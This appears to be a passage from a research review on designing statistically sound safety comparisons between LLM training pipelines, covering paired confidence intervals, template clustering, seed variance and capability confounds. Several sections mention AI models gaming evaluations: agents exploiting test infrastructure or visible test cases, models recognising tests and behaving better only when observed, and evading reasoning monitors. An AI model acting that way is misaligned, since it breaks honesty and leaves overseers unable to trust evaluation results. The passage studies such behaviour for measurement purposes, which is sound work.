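A reasoning model may never reach a final answer, for example because it runs out of tokens. VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate on AILuminate is 18.3%, but the same outputs would give a rate of 11.7% if missing answers counted as safe and 47.8% if they counted as unsafe.

Latif and colleagues report the rate among recorded answers together with the share of prompts answered, because a missing answer is not a refusal. To compare two versions of a model, they also looked at just the prompts that both had answered. This keeps the prompts the same for both versions, but it can introduce its own bias if the prompts a model fails to answer are the ones it would have handled worst.

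A reasoning model can write harmful instructions while thinking and then refuse in its answer, so its score depends on whether the reasoning is counted. In the Qwen3 models, switching on reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points when harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer counted, and by 1.7 to 9.1 points when only the final answer did. Counting the reasoning matters more for an open model, whose users can read it, than for a product that hides it. But it also gives a reasoning model more text in which to fail than a model that answers directly, so a comparison between the two should include both scores.

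### Honesty, sycophancy and agentic conduct

Tests of honesty often measure accuracy instead. A model can fail TruthfulQA because it believes a common misconception, which is an error but not a lie. To test honesty, researchers have to ask a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then check whether it says something else when it has a reason to. The promise-breaking test on o3's checkpoints is closer to this, because the model knew what it had promised.

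A sycophancy test in which every user is wrong has the same flaw as a test made up only of harmful requests, because a model that contradicts everyone gets a perfect score. Adding users who are right solves this, and the score can then measure how much the user's opinion changes the model's answer. Ulurmak and Kurban note that results also vary with the task's design, so two sycophancy scores are comparable only if they come from the same test.

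In agentic tasks, the score should depend on what the model did, such as which files it changed or which messages it sent. Anthropic's reward-hacking study showed that good conduct in chat does not guarantee good conduct in these tasks. But an agent that declines the task or can't carry it out also does no harm, so a comparison should report the rate of completed tasks alongside the rate of harmful actions. In OpenAI's trait-training study, a large drop in misaligned behavior on one test nearly disappeared when the comparison was limited to cases where neither model refused. Agents can also interfere with the scoring. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by the evaluator METR on frontier models that exploited the test's infrastructure or its visible test cases instead of doing the task.

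### Rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates from different publications is often meaningless. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the test draws on, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability well.

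Their analogy is a medical trial that compares survival after three years under one treatment with survival after two years under another. More patients would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't make the comparison fairer. Similarly, a rate of success within ten tries, scored by one judge, can't be fairly compared with a rate of success on one try, scored by another, however many prompts each team used. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that developers of frontier models apply consistently, so most published rates have this problem.

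Changing only the requests may distort a comparison less. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the same attacks, judge and number of tries on two benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the model rankings correlated at 0.91 or higher on every measure. But their models ranged from an untrained base model to safety-trained assistants, and such different models are easier to rank consistently than two similar pipelines.

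### Safety scores that track capability

A model can improve on some safety tests just by becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was among the chat models of the time. They took 26 models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and found the combination of scores that varied most between models. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a general capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on this score.

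Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Developers often measure alignment with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test how much people or AI judges like a model's answers. Their correlations with capability were 79% and 62%, respectively. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these alignment scores were much like additional capability tests. This matters for judging RLHF because its largest measured gain is in ratings of this kind.

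Using the same base model only partly controls for capability, since post-training changes capability too. Tülu 3 8B's mathematics score rose by 12 points between SFT and the final model. Greater capability can raise or lower safety scores. A more capable model may avoid more factual errors, but it may also understand a disguised request that a weaker model would fail to follow. A correlation across 26 unrelated models can't establish that capability caused a particular difference between two pipelines, but reporting a capability score beside the safety scores shows when that explanation is possible. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good.

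### When models recognize tests

Relying on any of these scores means assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. The model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

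Two equally safe pipelines can score differently if their models recognize tests at different rates. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the cases they take to be real and 1% of those they take to be tests. One recognizes 20% of the tests and the other 80%. Their measured misbehavior rates are 8.2% and 2.8%, so the second looks about three times as safe, although the two would behave identically in use.

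Researchers can count how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Prompts from real use offer a second check, as in OpenAI's trait-training study. Even with these checks, standard tests may not be enough. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that on most standard safety tests, models whose training led them to break rules only when unobserved scored much like the models they were built from.

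### A minimum set of scores

The smallest adequate set pairs each safety score with a second figure that would expose a misleading result.

| Score | Report with it | What the pairing guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate on plain harmful requests | Over-refusal on similar harmless requests | A model that refuses too much |
| Success rate of at least two unlike attacks | Success after one try and after the full number | A weakness that one attack or one try would miss |
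| Sycophancy and honesty | Results when the user is right, or when the model has no reason to lie | A model that always disagrees, or that is only misinformed |
| Harmful actions in agentic tasks | Share of tasks completed, and signs of test recognition | An agent that does nothing, or behaves only when tested |

The share of missing answers, the judge's error rates for each model, and a general capability score also apply to every row. To estimate the error rates, people have to label some responses the judge classified as safe as well as some it flagged. Otherwise, the harmful answers it missed won't be counted.

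The two attacks should work in different ways, because Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was harder to break than its parent model with iterative rewriting but easier to break with gradient search. The cost of reaching 50% success is worth adding if the attacks differ greatly in price. When two pipelines share a base model and are tested with the same attack, the success rate after each try gives most of the information that the cost would.

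One pipeline will often be better on some rows and worse on others. An average would hide these differences, and the right weight for each row depends on the product. Harmful actions matter most for a coding agent that can delete files, while over-refusal and sycophancy matter more for an assistant that answers questions about health.

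## How should a comparison of pipelines be designed?

Someone choosing an assistant needs to know whether one released model is safer than another, while a developer planning a training run needs to know whether one pipeline tends to produce safer models than another. Testing the two models on enough prompts, with enough sampled responses, can settle the first question. The second also requires training several models with each pipeline, because further tests of one model from each only give more detail about those two training runs.

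Most published findings about BERT, an early language model from Google, rested on a few released checkpoints, so a finding could reflect the training procedure or the luck of one run. To separate the two, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained 25 versions of BERT for *The MultiBERTs* (2021) that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data.

Adding test prompts can't make up for too few training runs. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the randomness in a model's sampled answers is independent from one prompt to the next, so it averages out over a long test. A training seed, however, changes the whole model and can raise the unsafe rate on many prompts at once, so its effect doesn't average out in the same way.

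### The error in a gap between two models

Suppose two models answer the same n prompts. Let dᵢ be the difference between their scores on prompt i. It is 1 if only model A gives harmful help, −1 if only model B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences, d̄, is the gap in unsafe rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its standard error as

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

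and the 95% confidence interval as d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. The formula treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set that the researchers could have used.

Statisticians call this prompt-by-prompt comparison "pairing". Many prompts are usually difficult for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation. In the OLMo 3 audit, the gap between Think and Instruct on 436 SORRY-Bench prompts was 3.7 points, with a paired interval of 1.2 to 6.2. Treating the two unsafe rates as independent would have widened the interval to roughly 0.6 to 6.8. Pairing therefore narrowed the interval as much as adding about 50% more prompts would have.

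The same formula shows how large a test needs to be. To detect a true gap of size δ four times out of five, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

prompts, where V is the variance of dᵢ. The interval from the OLMo 3 audit implies that V was about 0.07. At that value, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,400 prompts, more than three times as many as SORRY-Bench contains.

Sampling several responses to each prompt also reduces the error, up to a limit. In an example by Miller, prompts vary evenly in difficulty, from ones a model always gets right to ones it always gets wrong. Compared with sampling one response per prompt, sampling two cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts.

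Wang estimated the combined benefit of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and both together to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the benefit for refusals could be larger or smaller.

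Setting the temperature to zero also removes the randomness between responses, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce error. A model that gives harmful help 40% of the time at its normal temperature might always refuse at zero, and the test would miss the problem. Setting the temperature to zero also may not reduce the error. In a true-or-false example, it triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions, because the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong. Fraser and colleagues note that safety benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. It is sensible to test both models at the temperature the product will use.

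*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that intervals based on these formulas are often far too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model gives no harmful help on 200 prompts, its calculated standard error is zero, even though a model with a true unsafe rate of 1.5% would get the same result about one time in 20. The paper recommends several alternatives, including Bayesian intervals.

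### Prompts that share a template or topic

Many safety tests reuse material across prompts. The 1,212 template-based jailbreaks in the 150-model study combine 91 templates with 300 harmful requests. If a model has learned to resist one template, it will probably do better on every prompt that uses it. The simple formula would still count each of those prompts as separate evidence.

Miller corrects for this by adding up the deviations within each group of related prompts before squaring them:

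SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (dᵢ − d̄))² )

If the differences within a group are uncorrelated, the corrected standard error is close to the one from the simple formula. If they are very highly correlated, each group counts as roughly one observation. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error of a single model's score was three times the uncorrected one.

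For groups of equal size m, the correction multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same group. The template-based jailbreaks average about 13 prompts per template. If ρ were 0.3, the variance would be 4.6 times as large, and the 1,212 prompts would give about the same precision as 260 unrelated ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between versions of the test when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling the templates as whole groups raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates provide little information about how much templates vary. Qiu got much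 closer to 95% by estimating ρ from a separate set of questions and widening the intervals accordingly. A safety team with only a few templates could likewise take ρ from earlier results on similar prompts.

Whether to group prompts by topic depends on the claim. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories. If the claim concerns only those categories, any new version of the test would include them all, so the choice of categories adds no error. If the claim is about harmful requests in general, the categories are themselves a sample, and researchers should group the prompts by category. An experiment by Qiu supports this distinction. When the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between versions of a mathematics test, the usual intervals contained the true score 58% of the time, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed.

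A test may also use one judge and one wording of the judge's instructions to score every response. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that 95% intervals that ignore the error from these choices become less reliable as the test grows. A larger test narrows the interval without correcting the judge's bias. Repeating the scoring with other judges and wordings shows how much the result depends on them.

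### A controlled design

To attribute a gap to part of a pipeline, researchers have to control the training as well as the test:

1. Start both pipelines from the same base checkpoint.
2. Change one component, such as the SFT data or the preference algorithm. If the change calls for new settings, tune both pipelines equally.
3. Run each pipeline with several seeds.
4. Repeat the comparison on several base models.
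5. Test every model with the same prompts, system prompt, decoding settings and judge.
6. Score the model after every stage, to find where a gap opens and whether a later stage closes it.

Latif and colleagues scored every released stage of OLMo 3, but they could not identify the cause of the gap between branches because each branch had only one training run and used different data.

Changing only one component is difficult even in a planned experiment. When Chang and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's safety data, they matched the number of safety examples (110,800) and the number of refusals of harmful requests (52,123). But the old data also contained 10,087 refusals of harmless requests, which the new data lacked. The experiment therefore can't show which property of the data made the difference.

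The same experiment shows why the fourth step is necessary. The new safety data reduced the average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks by 24 points for base models pretrained on the main dataset, but by only 16 and 14 points for those pretrained on two others. A team that used only the main dataset would have correctly found that the safety data lowers the rate, but would have overestimated the typical reduction.

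A good control repeats the procedure without the factor under study. Fraser and colleagues tested whether harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals because of the new text or the fine-tuning process itself. They had a Llama model answer the questions in their two datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose much less than after training on the original answers, so most of the damage came from the content of the data.

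Researchers should also choose their main score before they see the results, because with several scores and several stages, some difference will probably look significant by chance. Chang and colleagues recorded each prediction, and the rule for judging it, before running the experiment. They had expected the new safety data to make their models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but the models became less vulnerable.

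Comparing more pipelines also raises the risk of a false result. Six pipelines form 15 pairs, so if each pair has a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one is much higher. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) implements standard methods of this kind for language model tests.

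### How many training runs?

The 150-model study gives a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. Chang and colleagues estimated that the average non-refusal rate of a single model has a standard error of 3.44 points around the average for its pretraining dataset. Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

The following estimates are rough calculations from those figures, not results from the study. The difference between two single models has a standard error of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points. With three models on each side, the margin is about 5.5 points.

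Both margins include differences between pretraining runs, which are removed when the pipelines start from the same base model. Most of the remaining variation is between post-training seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The table extends the calculation to pipelines with a shared base model and to refusals of harmless requests, giving 95% margins in percentage points.

| Design | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
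|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining runs, one model per pipeline | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Separate pretraining runs, three models per pipeline | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Same base model, one run per pipeline | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Same base model, three runs per pipeline | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Using the same base model for both pipelines helps most when comparing over-refusal, which varies a lot between pretraining runs. With one run per pipeline on a shared base, only a gap of about 6 points or more can be detected reliably on either score. The exact numbers apply only to the small models in that study, and only if both pipelines vary equally between seeds.

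A shared base model removes only what affects both pipelines equally. The gap itself may be larger on one base model than on another. Let σ_gap be the standard deviation of the true gap between base models, and σ_seed the standard deviation between post-training seeds. With B base models and S runs of each pipeline on each one, the standard error of the average gap is

SE = √( σ_gap² / B + 2σ_seed² / (B × S) )

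Adding seeds shrinks only the second term, while adding base models shrinks both. If σ_gap is 3 points and σ_seed is 2.1, three runs of each pipeline on one base model give a standard error of about 3.5 points. One run of each pipeline on three base models also takes six training runs, but gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. When only a few training runs are possible, more base models are therefore better than more seeds for supporting a general claim about a pipeline. If the developer will only ever use one base model, σ_gap doesn't matter and more seeds are better.

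The margins in the table are also calculated as if the variation between runs were known. A team that has to estimate it from a few of its own runs needs a wider interval. Suppose the gaps for three base models are 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6 and its standard error is 1.15, but with only three values the correct multiplier is 4.3 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore about 1 to 11 points, compared with 3.7 to 8.3 if 1.96 were used.

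Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for variation across runs and prompts together. It draws random sets of the available training runs and test prompts, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average gap, and does this many times to see how much the gap varies. If both pipelines started from the same base checkpoints, each draw keeps the matching models together, which preserves the benefit of pairing. With only two or three runs, resampling has the same weakness as with ten templates, and the interval will probably be too narrow.

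### Rankings that reverse

With one model per pretraining dataset, Chang and colleagues ranked two datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. The error rate was 45% when the real difference between the datasets was less than 1 point and below 1% when it was at least 8 points. Comparing post-training pipelines on a shared base model should produce fewer such errors, because chance variation in the base model affects both pipelines.

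Rankings of attacks are even less stable. The strongest template remained the strongest after a new pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. When one template led another by more than 20 points, the order still reversed 8.9% of the time on a model from another pretraining run, compared with 0.05% after a new post-training run on the same base.

A team should search for the best attack on each model separately, with the same budget for each. If it finds an attack on pipeline A's model and reuses it on pipeline B's, B's model may look safer only because nobody looked for its own weaknesses. The team should also measure each model's best attack on fresh responses, since the attack that scores highest out of many has usually done so partly by chance.

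### When only one run is affordable

Repeating post-training often takes less compute than repeating pretraining. In the 150-model study, one post-training run took about 30 hours on an H200, an NVIDIA graphics processor, and generating and judging the model's responses took about 1.9 more. A pretraining run took about 745 hours, enough to post-train and test 23 models. For larger models, or with long reinforcement learning stages, even one extra post-training run can take a great deal of compute.

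A team that can run each pipeline only once should limit its claim to the two resulting models. It can still measure the difference between them precisely by using many varied prompts, sampling several responses to each, and reporting a paired confidence interval. To estimate roughly how much runs vary, it can repeat only the stage it changed, starting from the same earlier checkpoint. This leaves out variation from the earlier stages, but it is much better than assuming that runs don't vary.

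A team can also use smaller models. Post-training and testing a 150-million-parameter model took about 16 processor hours in total, roughly half as many as a 1-billion-parameter model. But the smaller models failed to refuse 78% of the jailbreaks by the judge's count, so a worse pipeline has less room to score worse. Another option is to take an estimate of the variation from published work, if the models, scores and typical unsafe rates are similar.

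Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces a different kind of error. Wang compared two training runs on a coding test. With one checkpoint from each run, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging five consecutive checkpoints from each raised it to 3.5. Averaging makes the difference between those two runs clearer, but it can't show whether new runs would differ in the same way, because all five checkpoints in a run share a seed.

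### What developers should disclose

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error with every score, along with the paired difference and the correlation between the models' scores. Results for each prompt are even more useful because they let outsiders calculate paired and clustered errors themselves, including for comparisons with later models. A company can release these results without releasing the model's weights. Chang and colleagues published their judge's labels with prompt identifiers but left out the responses, which avoids spreading harmful text.

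A developer making a claim about a pipeline should also name the exact starting checkpoint and describe the data, algorithms and settings of each stage. Scores from the intermediate checkpoints show where safety improved or declined. The developer should report the decoding settings, system prompt and judge as well, since any of them can change the score.

The number of training runs and the rule for choosing which one to release are just as important. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.1 points, the safest of five will be about 2.4 points better than their average. That advantage can be real for people who use the released model. But if the developer compares that model with a single run of an older pipeline, the new pipeline will appear 2.4 points safer on average even if the two are equally good.
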